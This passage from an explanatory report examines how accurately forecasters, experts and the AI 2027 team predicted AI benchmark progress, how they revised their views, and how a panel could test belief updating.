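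In a narrower test, AI Digest compared survey respondents who expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030 with those who expected this later. Both groups forecast the research-related benchmarks about equally well. The second group's average score was slightly higher (0.059 compared with −0.014), but chance could easily explain the difference.

The forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show that such AI will arrive in 2030, because those who expected it later were right about the benchmarks too. The AI Futures Project noted that the forecasters' median date was 2030 and that they had been about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that the world was on track for 2030. The result supports both groups' view of the near future but doesn't resolve their disagreement about 2030.

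Some of the tournament's remaining questions will resolve in 2030 and may be more informative. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 if he doesn't.

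### Whether people changed their minds

Forecasters have moved toward the results, though usually not far. Between LEAP's first and eighth waves, superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact about twice as much as experts did, and the public hardly changed. Superforecasters had been the most surprised in the 2022 tournament, so their larger shift is what we would expect if they were learning from their errors. But FRI didn't ask why people had changed their expectations, and other news about AI may have persuaded them.

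Forecasters also seem not to have adjusted for past errors. In September 2025, FRI published its finding that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. When LEAP's panelists forecast LiveCodeBench Pro that November and December, the median expert forecast was again far too low. The panel's time-horizon forecasts from the following spring may prove too low as well. Many panelists may never have read FRI's paper, and a different set of experts had made the earlier forecasts, but an organiser can't assume that forecasts will improve once a track record is published.

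People can also react too strongly. Before the o3 announcement, the AI Digest survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result. Afterwards it was about 10% too high. Epoch AI's reviewer had made the same mistake, writing in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. However, different people answered the survey before and after the announcement, so the shift doesn't measure how much any individual's forecast changed.

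The *AI 2027* team has described its own revisions in the most detail. It moved its expected dates for advanced AI later during 2025 and slightly earlier in 2026. After METR's trial, the team lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research. Kokotajlo moved his forecast for an automated coder one month earlier because the world seemed to be following the scenario at about 75% of its pace. The model behind *AI 2027* had predicted superhuman coding by December 2028, but Lifland distrusted it and said 2030, which he now thinks looks like the better forecast. He still adds time to the newer model's forecasts, though less than before.

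Todd says that he corrected his two main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. This is a self-report, like the accounts from *AI 2027*'s authors, and the developers in METR's trial showed how unreliable self-reports can be.

A panel could test this directly. Before a target resolves, the organiser would ask everyone how each possible outcome would change their view of some larger question. After it resolves, she would show the result to a random half of the panel, ask everyone the larger question again, and then show the result to the other half. The difference between the two halves' answers would measure the effect of seeing the result, and comparing it with the earlier answers would show whether people change their minds as much as they said they would.
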